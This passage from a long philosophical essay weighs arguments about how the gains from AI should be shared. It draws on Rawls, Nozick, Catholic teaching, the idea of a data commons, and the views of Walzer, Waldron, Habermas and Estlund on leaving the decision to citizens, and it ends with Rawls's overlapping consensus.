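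These were simple classification models, so the figures may not carry over to today's systems. But a small minority of people produce much of the content on sites like Wikipedia and YouTube, and this cause of the inequality probably does carry over. The roughly two billion people without internet access have produced almost none of that content, so a dividend based on how much data people contributed would pay the poorest people least. Vincent and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to value individual data at all, and to spend the money on education or infrastructure, for instance.

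Furendal drops individual contributions for a different reason, which is that one person's data are worth almost nothing alone. He instead treats all recorded culture, including the work of the dead, as a digital commons, a resource that everyone owns together. AI companies are then enclosing this commons, much as landowners once fenced off common land. He notes that Thomas Paine, in the 1790s, wanted everyone to receive a grant at 21 as compensation for the loss of common land. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs similarly describes the taxes that would fund a basic income as fees for using what everybody inherited. If recorded culture is a commons, a woman who has never been online has the same claim to the gains from AI as a prolific blogger.

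A sceptic will point out that fencing a field takes it from everyone else, whereas a web page is still there after a company has copied it. Furendal raises this objection himself, suggesting that AI companies may be like the builders of a hydroelectric plant, who own the electricity but leave the stream flowing for others to use. He answers that latecomers will have poorer material to work with, because the leading companies have already used most of the good human writing, AI-generated pages are filling the web, and AI is undermining the news sites that paid people to write. He wrote this in 2024, and developers have kept making better models since, so the shortage may hold latecomers back less than he expected. The damage to journalism does not depend on that forecast, and it harms readers as well as rival companies.

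Furendal admits that the commons argument supports compensation but not public ownership of AI companies. The argument also fits badly with the most popular ways of funding that compensation. A start-up that trains a model on the whole web and then goes bankrupt has used as much of the commons as a company that earns billions. If compensation is a fee for use, the start-up owes it too. The Windfall Clause, which charges nothing until profits are enormous, would collect nothing from most companies that used the commons.

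### Goods meant for everyone

Catholic teaching has a much older idea of common ownership. According to the principle of the universal destination of goods, God gave the earth to the whole human family to sustain everyone's life. People have a right to private property, but that right always comes second to this purpose. In his May 2026 encyclical (a papal letter), *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV extends the principle to "patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data". He objects when these goods stay in the hands of a few without adequate sharing and access.

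Leo does not need to show that everyone helped to build AI, because he bases the claim to a share on being human. His argument is harder to extend from land to algorithms, because people made the algorithms and nobody made the land. Paine's argument covers only the uncultivated earth. A Catholic could reply that growing grain takes work too, and that the tradition has still allowed a starving person to take some. That reply is strongest for food and medicine. It is less clear that it gives a comfortable person a claim to part of a software company's profits, and Leo does not set an amount.

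Someone who does not believe in God may reject the premise, and even those who accept it may find it demanding. It applies to every patent, including those of Catholic universities and hospitals. It also gives future generations a right to the earth's goods, so a fund that spent everything on the present generation would be hard to defend. It does not lead straight to a basic income, because Leo also upholds subsidiarity, the principle that higher authorities should not take over what families and local communities can do. He wants to move beyond "paternalistic or welfare-based management" and give people a part in decisions, so a monthly payment from a distant government or company would not be enough.

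### The rules of the world economy

Rawls applied principles of justice to a society's main institutions partly because these shape people's lives from the start. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, following several other philosophers, argue that the world economy is similar because it depends on cooperation, has rules enforced by sanctions, and greatly affects people who never chose to take part. Hunger affects 650 million people and stunted growth affects 150 million children, so the world economy fails even modest standards of justice. Some of its rules make things worse, such as trade rules that protect industries in rich countries while exposing those in poor ones. People who benefit from an unjust system should help to repair it.

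Critics may say that sharing the gains is the responsibility of rich states, which write most of the rules. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that rich states come first, but they argue that AI companies also benefit from the system and are unusually able to improve living standards. If states do not act, more of the responsibility falls on the companies. The most that sharing could require depends on which principle of justice applies globally. Some philosophers want only a decent minimum for everyone, while others want global institutions to work to the advantage of the worst off, which would require much more.

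The debt in this argument is older than AI, so an oil company or a bank may owe it too. Citizens of wealthy countries may also owe it, since they share responsibility according to Iris Marion Young, a philosopher on whom Gabriel and Kasirzadeh draw. The people who would receive Sanders' dividend are therefore among those who owe. An AI company also could not settle its debt by paying into a global fund while it lobbied to keep the unfair rules.

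Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the five arguments together establish that everyone should get something significant, but they do not say how much or by what means. They allow that ordinary sales may be enough where high prices do not keep people out. A good free chatbot would be a material benefit, so this could disappoint people who want a dividend. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that markets alone will be enough for AI, partly because so many people lack the necessary infrastructure. But their conclusion rules out much less than it seems to, and counts more clearly against the Chamberlens, who kept the obstetric forceps to themselves, than against a rich company with a billion satisfied users.

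### Making the worst off as well off as possible

Rawls's difference principle specifies how much to share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives the example of a three-person society that can choose among incomes of 12, 10 and 9; 4, 22 and 13; or 20, 8 and 8. Someone who cared only about total income would pick 4, 22 and 13, which adds up to 39. The difference principle selects 12, 10 and 9, because the poorest person gets 9, more than in either of the other distributions.

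Applied to the gains from AI, the principle would let a founder become a trillionaire if every other arrangement left the poorest people with less. It would also rule out a generous dividend if a larger one were sustainable. Gabriel extends it to the design of AI systems, which should leave the worst off as well off as any alternative design could, not just a little better off than before. For example, a company might be able either to automate a warehouse completely or to build tools that raise its workers' pay. Taxing the automated warehouse might provide the workers with the same income. But Rawls counted the social bases of self-respect among the goods that a society distributes, and the workers might lose those with their jobs. Gabriel concludes that redistribution afterwards cannot do everything that justice requires.

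If one policy gave the poorest people $10 a year more than another and gave the owners of AI an extra $10 trillion, the difference principle would favour the first policy, at least if the new fortunes did no harm to anyone's liberty or opportunities. Many egalitarians who quote Rawls in support of sharing would hesitate to accept that. Rawls also meant the principle for a single society. Philosophers such as Charles Beitz and Simon Caney apply similar principles to the whole world, but few Americans belong to the worst-off group worldwide.

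### Keeping what one has justly acquired

Nozick, in *Distributive Justice*, rejects the idea that somebody has to share out the gains. He argues that there is no central distribution, and that we are not like children whose pie someone has cut badly. People get what they have from one another. He would object that the three distributions above don't show whether the person with 4 is the slave of the person with 22. Rawls could answer that he put basic liberties before the difference principle, which would rule out slavery whatever the incomes. But for Nozick, whether a distribution is just depends entirely on how it came about.

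Nozick's best-known example concerns the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. It starts from whatever distribution of income the reader thinks is just. A million fans then each pay 25 cents to watch Chamberlain play, and he ends up with $250,000. Nozick argued that if the fans had a right to their money, they had a right to give it to Chamberlain, and he could not see how the new distribution became unjust. The owners of an AI company could make the same argument about the money its subscribers pay.

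Rawls replied that people earn their income under public rules that include taxes, so a tax that Chamberlain could have foreseen takes nothing he was entitled to keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article objects that the economy changes unpredictably, so a government that keeps trying to do its best for the poorest will have to keep changing the rules. Proposals for sharing AI companies' gains differ in how foreseeable they are. The Windfall Clause states its rates in advance, and since firms would sign it voluntarily, Nozick could not object. Sanders' one-time tax would fall on people who invested under different rules, which even someone who accepts Rawls's reply could find unfair.

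The entitlement theory depends on an account of how people first come to own things, and Nozick never gave a full one. He joked that pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea does not make a person the owner of the sea, so mixing one's work with something is not always enough to own it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that property gives everyone else a duty to keep off, and they ask how one company's act could create that duty for strangers. The copyright disputes over AI training raise the same question.

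### The limits that Nozick accepted

*Anarchy, State and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974) does limit acquisition, through a proviso adapted from John Locke. Under this Lockean proviso, nobody can gain a permanent right to something unowned if that leaves others worse off because they can no longer use it. The owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge what he likes, even if he came to own the last one because the others dried up. But a medical researcher who invents a drug may refuse to sell it except on her own terms, because she made it from chemicals that anyone could buy.

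An AI model looks more like the drug than the water hole, as long as other companies can get chips, electricity and data. A company that bought most of the world's land and energy would be closer to owning the water hole. But Nozick's proviso does not protect a translator who loses her job to AI, because he excluded harm that comes from competition. It gives little protection against anything short of catastrophe. Anyone who uses Nozick to defend AI profits also has to accept that the Chamberlens were entitled to hide their forceps while women died in labour, because they made them from ordinary materials.

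Some of Nozick's conclusions are less favorable to owners. He thought a patent wrongs people who later make the same invention independently, and he suggested limiting patents to roughly the time independent discovery would have taken. If rival laboratories are a few months apart, a patent on an AI technique would last a few months. But he did not require anyone to publish secrets, so a company could still keep its methods to itself.

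Bruenig (2013), in *The Nozickian case for Rawls' difference principle*, tries to extend the proviso much further. He counts people as worse off under an arrangement whenever another one would have been better for them, so only an economy that satisfies the difference principle leaves the worst off no worse off. This changes Nozick's test. Nozick compared people's situation with something like a world in which nobody had taken anything out of common ownership, and almost any modern economy does better than that. Still, Bruenig's argument raises a question for libertarians, because it is not obvious why AI owners should be judged against a world without property when a more relevant comparison might be a world in which the public held some of the shares.

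The largest difficulty is that if people's titles to property depend on a series of just steps, then theft, fraud or slavery anywhere in the series calls for redress. At the end of his chapter on distributive justice, Nozick admitted that past injustice might require a larger state for a time, although he thought introducing socialism as a punishment for our sins would go too far. He suggested that, without good historical records, a rough way to make amends might be to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, though he doubted this particular rule. He also warned that nobody could use his theory to condemn a scheme of transfer payments unless redress clearly could not justify it.

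An opponent of AI dividends who relies on Nozick must account for where the investors' money came from. *Present Payments, Past Wrongs*, an essay defending the libertarian position, answers that many present owners are innocent. It argues that a person who unknowingly buys stolen goods from a thief who has covered his tracks has done nothing wrong, and that the duty to correct old injustices is not comparable to the duty to respect property. This is a fair point about a retired teacher whose pension fund holds AI shares. But it makes history matter less, and the opponent was relying on history to show that the teacher's holding was just.

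### Effort, risk and luck

Most people who admire successful founders think the founders deserve their money. Nozick appealed to entitlement rather than desert, since an idle heir can be entitled to a fortune without deserving it. But desert has a long history and some support in the Declaration, whose Article 27 also protects the "moral and material interests" of authors, including scientists. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that people who contribute more may deserve more, and reject only the claim that inventors may keep all the benefits.

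If people deserve to be rewarded for effort, it is hard to see why the winners should receive so much more than the losers. Engineers at a laboratory that fails may have worked just as long and just as well. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that a stray Petri dish led to the discovery of penicillin and a glowing screen to the discovery of X-rays, and that researchers cannot know beforehand which projects will succeed. Anyone who strictly believes that rewards should follow effort should want to tax lucky companies and compensate unlucky ones that worked hard.

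Someone who believes that people deserve what the market pays them might argue from results instead of effort, saying that the founder of the winning company deserves more because her product helps more people. But much of her reward depends on timing, her rivals' actions and earlier work by others. She could therefore benefit the public greatly without deserving everything the market pays her.

Investors tend to appeal to risk instead. They could have lost everything, and someone had to put up the money. That seems to earn them a return, but investors whose companies failed took the same risk, and few people think the public should pay them back. The public also bears risk. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list this among further reasons for sharing, since developing powerful technology exposes many people to dangers they did not agree to. If bearing risk earns a reward, people who bear it with no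 chance of profit would seem to have an especially good claim.

### What it takes to keep people building

A more practical defender of AI profits can set aside the question of who deserves them and argue that without the prospect of profit there would be fewer gains to share. A levy that took almost everything would discourage investment, and the people who lost most might be those waiting for a cheap medicine or a better teacher. For this reason Gabriel and Kasirzadeh want technology developers to get a fair return.

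The incentive argument justifies only as much profit as investors need to build the system. If they would have built it for half the return, incentives give no reason to leave them the other half. Furendal doubts that private profit is the only way to pay for progress. He proposes public prizes for particular innovations, which would let companies recover their costs while everyone used the models for free. He also expects that many engineers would work on a large public project out of curiosity, and perhaps they would. But a prize committee has to know in advance what it wants, and markets sometimes produce things nobody had thought to ask for.

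A tax on profits from a model that already exists cannot discourage anyone from building it, so on a narrow view the incentive argument allows the government to take those profits. A surprise tax may therefore look efficient once, but it could lead investors to expect more such taxes and discourage them from funding new models. A tax schedule announced beforehand will affect what people build from the day of the announcement.

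The argument also has an odd implication for the people who make it. G. A. Cohen asked why talented people who accept the difference principle would demand high pay to do work that helps the poorest. If an executive could do the work for less but refuses, her refusal helps make the inequality necessary. A government that cannot force her to work may have to pay what she asks. But she can't tell the poorest that justice requires them to accept the inequality, since she could have worked for less.

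The table sets out where each argument leads. For the last three, the claim is to keep the gains or to earn them.

| Argument | Who has the claim | Where it stops | Who owes | Hardest implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | People whose basic needs go unmet | When everyone has enough | States, then whoever can help | One man may own everything if he provides for everyone else |
| Beneficence | Anyone who would gain a great deal | When giving costs too much | Anyone able to help | Ordinary earners in rich countries may have to give a lot |
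| Luck of birth | Anyone worse off through bad luck | When no unchosen inequality is left | Fortunate people and their governments | A national dividend may widen the gap |
| Common knowledge | Everyone, by presumption | No fixed limit | Anyone who profits from shared knowledge | Most income is open to the same claim |
| Payment for data | People who supplied data | At the value of their data | Developers | The poorest people get least |
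| Data commons | Everyone, as joint owners | At the value taken from the commons | Every developer who uses it | Developers that lose money owe too |
| Universal destination of goods | Everyone, including future generations | No fixed limit | Owners, under rules that states set | It covers all patents, and cash alone is not enough |
| World economy | Everyone who lives under its rules | When the rules and their results are just | Those who benefit, rich states first | People who receive a dividend may also owe |
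| Difference principle | The worst-off group | When no alternative would give them more | Society, through its institutions | Vast new fortunes are just if the poorest gain slightly |
| Entitlement | Whoever acquired the gains justly | At the Lockean proviso and redress for past wrongs | Everyone else, who must leave the holdings alone | Old injustices may justify large transfers |
| Desert | People who worked or took risks | At a reward that matches the effort or risk | Whoever benefits from the work | Hard-working failures deserve as much as winners |
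| Incentives | Investors and inventors | At the least that keeps them building | Customers and taxpayers | Nothing justifies profit above that level |

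## The case for leaving the decision to citizens

Every argument in the table commits its supporters to something awkward, and people will disagree about which commitments to accept. But suppose a panel of philosophers correctly worked out the share of the gains that justice gives each person on earth. Many democratic theorists think the panel would still have no right to put its answer into effect, and neither would a president or chief executive who had read its report. In their view, citizens would have the right to decide, even if they were about to choose something worse.

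### A right to act wrongly

In *Philosophy and Democracy* (1981), the American political theorist Michael Walzer defends leaving such decisions to citizens. He is willing to accept that philosophers can discover objective truths about justice, but he thinks the people's claim to rule rests on their being subject to the laws, not on what they know. Following Rousseau, he argues that people who must obey the laws are free only if they also make them. So the people have "a right to act wrongly" within some area. Walzer's example is a redistributive income tax. Critics may tell citizens that the pattern of redistribution they have chosen is unjust and try to change their minds, but nobody has the authority to correct it for them.

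Walzer sets two limits on what the people may decide. They may not single out particular individuals or groups for special treatment, and they may not give away their future right to decide or take it from some of their fellow citizens. Sanders' 50% levy on the largest AI companies is a hard case for the first limit. The rule is general in form, but it would cover so few companies that everyone could name them. A court would have to ask whether Congress chose the threshold because of the size of the gains or to target those firms. Walzer rejects a third limit, that the people must choose what is right, because someone else would then have to judge when they had failed.

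Walzer illustrates the danger by imagining that a country writes Rawls's difference principle into its constitution. Judges would have to decide whether the people bringing a case were the worst-off group and what the state owed them. In dividing the gains from AI, they might have to compare warehouse workers with home carers and estimate whether a larger dividend would slow growth enough to leave both worse off. Decisions about taxes and budgets would pass from elected representatives to courts. Walzer thinks citizens have the right to adopt such an amendment, and could later repeal it, but that they would be unwise to give up so much control.

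The philosopher Richard Wollheim had argued that this kind of democrat contradicts herself. She concludes that policy A ought to be enacted, but when the majority chooses policy B, her belief in democracy commits her to thinking that B ought to be enacted too. Walzer answers that she should have concluded only that A is the policy the people ought to choose. He imagines two buttons on her desk, one for each policy. On this view, a woman's certainty that a worldwide AI fund is just does not entitle her to press its button. She may argue, campaign and vote for the fund, but she has to accept that she may lose.

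Walzer distinguishes validating a principle, which is the philosopher's work of showing that it is true, from authorising it, which only citizens can do. A philosopher who enters politics has only the same rights as any other citizen.

### Living with people who disagree

Walzer's argument would hold even if all philosophers agreed, whereas Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, starts from the fact that people disagree. His *Law and Disagreement* (1999) describes the "circumstances of politics", in which people feel the need for a common decision but disagree about what it should be. *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics* (Latham-Gambi, 2020) compares this with the older idea that justice matters only where resources are limited, since people who agreed on everything would not need politics, just as people with plenty of everything would not need rules for dividing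 it.

Citizens disagree about how to share the gains from AI, but they need a common rule. A country cannot have one tax law for people who accept Robert Nozick's argument against redistributive taxation and another for people who reject it, so it has to decide for everyone whether the owners of AI companies owe a levy.

Waldron concludes that people must choose a procedure without relying on the views they are arguing about. The political theorist Charles Beitz had objected that equal respect depends on what a procedure decides as well as how it decides. Waldron replied that this objection has some merit, but that nobody can apply it on behalf of a whole society, because people disagree about which decisions show equal respect. Suppose a committee tried to adopt the voting system most likely to produce a just AI dividend. Followers of Nozick would want a system that protected shareholders,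 and luck egalitarians would want one that favoured the unlucky, so the committee would have to settle their dispute before it could choose a voting system to settle it. Waldron instead proposes debate followed by a majority vote in which everyone's view counts equally.

Latham-Gambi adds that setting aside the disputed principles lets the losers see the result as something their community did. If the designers had built a theory of justice into the rules, everyone who rejected it would have lost before the debate began.

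### Philosophers as participants

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas doubted that the panel could have found its answer alone. In *Morality and Ethical Life* (1988), he holds that a moral rule is valid only if everyone it concerns could consent to it as a participant in open argument, where only the better argument has force. One person can work through Rawls's veil of ignorance alone, but Habermas wanted the people concerned to take part, because they may have to explain their interests to one another and may come to understand those interests differently as they do.

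Habermas thought that moral philosophy can explain what judging impartially involves, but that it has no "privileged access to particular moral truths". He suggested that history and the social sciences could help more than philosophy with some of the great problems of the time, including hunger in poor countries and unemployment and growing inequality in rich ones. He still wrote about politics constantly, as a public intellectual trying to improve the debate. *The philosopher as engaged citizen* defends this approach, partly because a direct role in making policy would damage theory, which should aim at truth. Habermas told an audience in Dublin in 2010 that intellectuals "don't know better and are not infallible", as Gillespie reports in *Holding torch for public role of philosophy*.

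Walzer also distrusted ideal conversations. He thought the philosopher was usually the only real person in them, since anyone else would have to either reason identically or bring in a personal history that spoiled the result. This is a good objection to claims about what people would agree to under perfect conditions. It is a weaker objection to Habermas's demand that people actually talk, although real discussions rarely meet his standard. Someone working two jobs, for example, will probably miss the meeting about the AI dividend, and Habermas admitted that discussion cannot by itself create the conditions that let everyone join in.

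He did not expect consensus on everything. Where only particular interests conflict, he thought a compromise was enough, provided people reached it by a fair procedure. A legislature could therefore settle on an AI tax rate between what companies want and what unions want without proving that the figure is just.

### Control of the companies

A dividend would not satisfy a democrat who accepts these arguments, because private companies would still decide what AI to build and when to release it. Furendal notes that in 2023 companies released 108 foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that power many AI products, and universities released 28. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's controlling shareholder, chair and chief executive. Voters can influence such companies through regulation, but Furendal argues that this may not be enough, because the decision-makers have no mandate from the people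 affected. That would be a problem even if both groups wanted the same things. He draws on the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued that whatever justifies democracy in a state also justifies it in a business.

Many people will think Dahl's argument goes too far, because it covers bakeries as well as AI laboratories, and a customer who dislikes a bakery can buy bread elsewhere. Furendal replies that the argument matters more for AI, presumably because nobody can easily opt out of an economy that AI has transformed.

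Furendal's more persuasive argument is that very rich companies can narrow a democracy's choices. Sometimes they lobby, but often they don't need to, because a government that expects investment to leave will keep taxes lower than its voters want. A citizen could receive a generous AI dividend every month and still find that no party dared to raise it. Furendal concludes that payments alone cannot solve this problem, but that some public ownership might. He suggests state-run AI companies, or company board seats for civil society groups and publicly controlled funds.

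Furendal mentions that public ownership has its own danger in an undemocratic state, where a small political elite can abuse whatever the state owns. Even in a democracy, the seven-member commission that would vote the public's shares under Sanders' bill would give citizens control only if they could find out what it was doing and replace its members.

Asking citizens only how to divide the gains from advanced AI assumes that somebody should produce them. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal raise the earlier question of whether democracies should allow companies to pursue artificial general intelligence at all. Such AI could match people across the full range of mental work, and its developers expect to build it within a few years. Lazar and Pascal warn that if the public does not shape the project now, it may lose the chance. Furendal likewise thinks that a democracy could choose how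 fast AI develops, and might reasonably choose either fast or slow development.

### Whether developers think like everyone else

Some critics object to the moral beliefs of the people who build AI. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, claims that many AI builders are utilitarians or close to it, while most of the public is not. The difference could affect who gets the gains. If AI systems turned out to be conscious and could get more happiness than humans from the same resources, a utilitarian would have reason to give them most of those resources. The essay cites a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that considers a compromise giving 99.99% of resources to such systems and the rest to humans, which few voters would see as sharing the gains widely.

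The evidence that developers hold such views is thin. It consists mainly of an estimate by one researcher, Andrew Critch, that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and a list of marriages, friendships and former jobs that connect senior staff to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. None of this measures what developers think about taxes or dividends. The proposed remedy is also odd for an essay that complains of undemocratic influence. It recommends that the government block utilitarian influence in AI companies and that AI systems follow "Eigenism", which says people should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected, although the public has not voted for that theory either.

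Walzer's distinction leads to a better objection, which is that a company should not act on an engineer's moral view in a matter that is for citizens to decide. This would be just as serious a problem if her view were a common one. She may still hold any moral view, however unusual, and try to persuade people of it.

### Asking the public

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 17 of them Nobel laureates, called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to prepare for the economic effects of AI. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Landemore complains that their statement mentions society only as something that will benefit. She has helped design citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. She now proposes a global version in three stages.

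Chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of users what they want AI to do and what it should never do. Companies can already do this, since ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a short draft that shows where regions differ. People from many countries would then discuss and revise the draft online, with AI facilitators. Next, national and local assemblies would meet, with referendums where possible, and send their results to a global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the final text would not be enforceable in court, but governments would face some consequences for ignoring it.

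Landemore admits that the draft would have limited legitimacy, because chatbot users do not represent humanity. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion and kept the constitutions. That is true, but women had to live under those laws in the meantime. She also cites an Economist investigation that found that many AI models hold more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries, so a model's summary could distort what people told it. The discussions among humans are supposed to catch such errors. Another problem is that a company running a consultation about taxing AI companies has a stake in the answer.

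Even a perfect consultation may have no power. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, grade schemes by how much power an organisation has handed over, on a scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars:

| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the organisation decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the organisation, which does as it likes |
| 2 | Produces a decision that takes effect unless the organisation vetoes it under rules set beforehand |
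| 3 | Produces a binding decision |
| 4 | Starts automatically when certain conditions arise, and binds |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes |

The experiments so far are near the bottom of the scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an AI model. Anthropic trained a research model on the results and later used one of the clauses in a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues say this is arguably level 1. A firm that had signed the Windfall Clause and asked a citizens' assembly where to send the money would be at level 1 if it could ignore the answer and at level 3 if it could not. Ovadya and colleagues do not recommend the top of the scale for everything, since an organisation that binds itself to a badly informed or unrepresentative group may have to carry out a bad decision. People could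 have a right to take part even if such discussions never changed anyone's mind.

### Unjust majorities

A majority might vote for an AI dividend that left out immigrants, or refuse to help people whose jobs had disappeared. Walzer's limits forbid a dividend that discriminates against some citizens, but they do not protect immigrants without citizenship or require anyone to help the unemployed.

In an article against letting judges strike down laws, Waldron (2006) points out that the people who lose a vote are not always the people whose rights are at stake. If comfortable voters outnumber the unemployed and abolish their benefits, the people outvoted are also the people harmed, and it makes sense to call this a tyranny of the majority. But if the unemployed are themselves divided over whether a cash dividend or free retraining would be fairer, those who lose the vote have been outvoted in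 a disagreement about justice, not tyrannized.

Waldron also observes that judges who disagree take a vote. Moving a decision from a legislature to a court changes who votes but keeps majority rule. The same is true of the panel of philosophers, since real philosophers would disagree about the dividend and would have to vote too. Their majority might be wiser, but its members would be unelected and the public could not remove them.

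However, Waldron's case assumes a society whose democratic institutions work reasonably well and whose citizens mostly care about rights. Furendal fears that AI could undermine those institutions by concentrating wealth. Workers replaced by machines might also have less power to make politicians listen. If AI companies could buy the result, leaving the decision to citizens would in practice mean leaving it to the companies' owners. Defenders of democracy can reasonably reply that such a country needs to repair its democracy, and that a panel of philosophers would be no harder to buy. But the owners could still buy the result until those repairs were made.

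### Who the citizens are

Letting citizens decide leaves open which citizens should decide. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that a group cannot settle its own membership by voting, because it would first have to know who could vote. He thought the best principle was to include everyone whose interests a decision affects. But whom it affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. Goodin avoided this circularity by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. If that is impossible, he thought, countries might have to limit their decisions to matters that affect only their own people, or compensate the outsiders they affect.

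Walzer held that a people may redistribute its own income but not a neighbouring nation's. His view looks badly incomplete here, because it doesn't settle whose income it is when a company in California profits from subscribers in India, using a model trained on text from all over the world. Under American law the profit belongs to the shareholders, so Congress can tax it. But the argument about common knowledge is meant to settle, among other things, whether people elsewhere also have a claim to it.

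Many philosophers think Goodin's principle would give votes to too many people. Nozick noted that when four men propose to the same woman, her answer greatly affects all of them, yet nobody thinks the five should vote on it. On a narrower principle, people are entitled to vote only on laws they have to obey. A farmer in Malawi does not have to obey an American tax law, so he would have no claim to vote on it.

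Kędziora (2019) explains in *Habermas and Rawls on an Epistemic Status of the Principles of Justice* that, for Habermas, a moral rule needs the agreement of everyone it might affect, while a law needs the assent of the citizens who live under it. Kędziora also notes, in discussing Rawls, that a law can be legitimate but unjust. An AI dividend for Americans alone might be such a law. A farmer in another country could rightly say that it wronged him, even though Americans were entitled to pass it.

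The narrower principle explains why the farmer has no vote in Congress. It doesn't give Congress the authority to decide how much of the gains belongs to America, and no other body has that authority at present. Governments could negotiate a division by treaty, but the countries where the AI companies are based would have far more bargaining power than the rest. Landemore's global assembly would include the farmer, or someone like him, but it could only make requests.

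### Why a vote and not a coin

Waldron's argument also seems to undermine itself. If reasonable people disagree about everything concerning justice, they presumably disagree about majority rule, so it needs a defence as much as the difference principle does. Any defence would be a philosophical argument that somebody could reject. Walzer concedes that nobody can defend a procedure without some substantive argument.

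Estlund (2000) argues in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement* that Waldron seems to believe that political power is legitimate only if it has a basis beyond reasonable objection, that no view about justice or legitimacy is beyond reasonable objection, and that majority decisions are nevertheless legitimate. These beliefs cannot all be true, because the first two together imply philosophical anarchism, the view that no government has legitimate authority over anyone.

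Waldron's suggested solution is that a law might have to be justifiable to a person before she has a duty to obey it, but not before the state may enforce it. An investor who reasonably rejected majority rule would then have no duty to pay the AI levy, but the government could still collect it. Estlund replied that if a state may force its laws on people who reasonably reject their basis, it could have enforced the best policy from the start without holding a vote.

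Estlund's own solution is to stop the regress. Anyone who thinks that some government could be legitimate has to treat certain objections as unreasonable, even when the people making them are neither crazy nor vicious. Democrats might have preferred to do without philosophy here, but it is needed to work out which objections those are. That task is much smaller than the panel's, because people can defend equal votes without first settling what a dentist owes to a farmer in Malawi.

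Estlund then asks whether fairness is enough to justify majority rule, and he thinks it is not. Tossing a coin between Sanders' fund and no fund would be perfectly fair to every citizen, and nobody would accept it. Waldron had an answer, which is that majority rule gives each person a greater chance of determining the result than a lottery in which officials draw one citizen's opinion from a hat. He is right about the mathematics. Suppose there are *n* voters, where *n* is odd, and each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. One person's vote decides the matter only if the others split evenly, and the chance of that is

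C(*n* − 1, (*n* − 1)/2) / 2^(*n* − 1),

where C counts the ways in which exactly half of the others could vote yes. For an assembly of 101 this is about 8%, while the lottery gives each member a chance of 1 in 101, or about 1%. But Estlund asks why a greater chance of being decisive should matter, if the aim is only to be fair. And if it did matter, the ideal legislature would be tiny, because with five members the chance rises to 37.5%. Waldron wants large and varied assemblies that debate before they vote.

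Estlund argues that those things are worth wanting because they make a good decision more likely. He thinks a democratic decision has authority both because the procedure is fair and because it has some tendency to get things right. Waldron found this hard to believe, since people who disagree about the right answer cannot check how often a procedure finds it. Estlund replies that scientists are usually in the same position, and that they trust a method because they have reason to think it would tend to find the truth, whatever the truth turned out to be.

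Latham-Gambi explains the problem with a coin toss differently. The toss is fair, but a people that uses one has not decided anything together. This helps explain why citizens can regard a vote as their own act. It is less helpful to someone who is sure the vote was a mistake and wants to know why she should go along with it. Estlund can at least tell her that the procedure does better than chance.

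Some evidence suggests that democracies do better than chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Amartya Sen's observation that no independent democracy with a fairly free press has ever had a substantial famine, because politicians who need votes have a reason to respond when poor people ask for help. The same pressure might stop a government from ignoring mass unemployment caused by AI. But everyone can recognise a famine and agrees that it is bad. Sen's observation is much weaker evidence that voters will choose well between an equal dividend and one that favours the poorest, because people disagree about what choosing well means in that case.

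Estlund thinks that even if getting things right matters, the wisest people should not rule, because citizens can reasonably object to any particular group proposed as wise. They have less reason to object to a large and varied assembly that debates and then votes. But his argument implies that some democratic decisions have more authority than others. A hurried vote on an AI fund, after a campaign paid for by the companies it would tax, would have less authority than a vote held after a year of open hearings, even if every citizen had one vote each time.

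## The case for agreeing on policy without agreeing on principles

A majority can pass an AI dividend without agreeing on why it is right. One senator may think everyone helped create AI, another may want to feed hungry children, and a third may fear riots. Some philosophers think that people who disagree deeply about justice should look for policies that each can support for their own reasons. If they succeed, fewer people have to live under a law they think is wrong.

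### Applying toleration to philosophy

The best-known version of this idea comes from Rawls. After *A Theory of Justice* appeared, he worried that his theory might seem to depend on claims about universal truth or the essential nature of persons, and he wrote *Justice as Fairness* (1985) to show that it did not. Europeans fought over religion for generations before accepting that people of different faiths could share a state, and Rawls proposed to "apply the principle of toleration to philosophy itself". He argued that a public view of justice should take no side on questions such as whether moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. It should start from convictions that nearly all citizens of a democracy share, such as that slavery is unjust, and from the idea of society as fair cooperation between free and equal people.

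Rawls's reason was practical. He thought that free people will always disagree about religion, morality and the purpose of life, and that a state could make them all accept one complete doctrine only by oppressing them. This applies to utilitarianism as much as to Catholicism. Someone who shares Cohen's interest in the most fundamental principles may be disappointed, but Rawls did not tell anyone to stop looking for them. He wanted citizens to be able to justify their institutions to one another in the meantime.

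In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) describes three citizens who support the same basic liberties for different reasons. A religious believer supports them because her faith teaches toleration. A follower of Kant or John Stuart Mill supports them because he thinks people should direct their own lives. A third citizen has no complete moral doctrine but thinks that political values such as fairness normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. Rawls compares the principles they share to theorems that people can reach from different premises.

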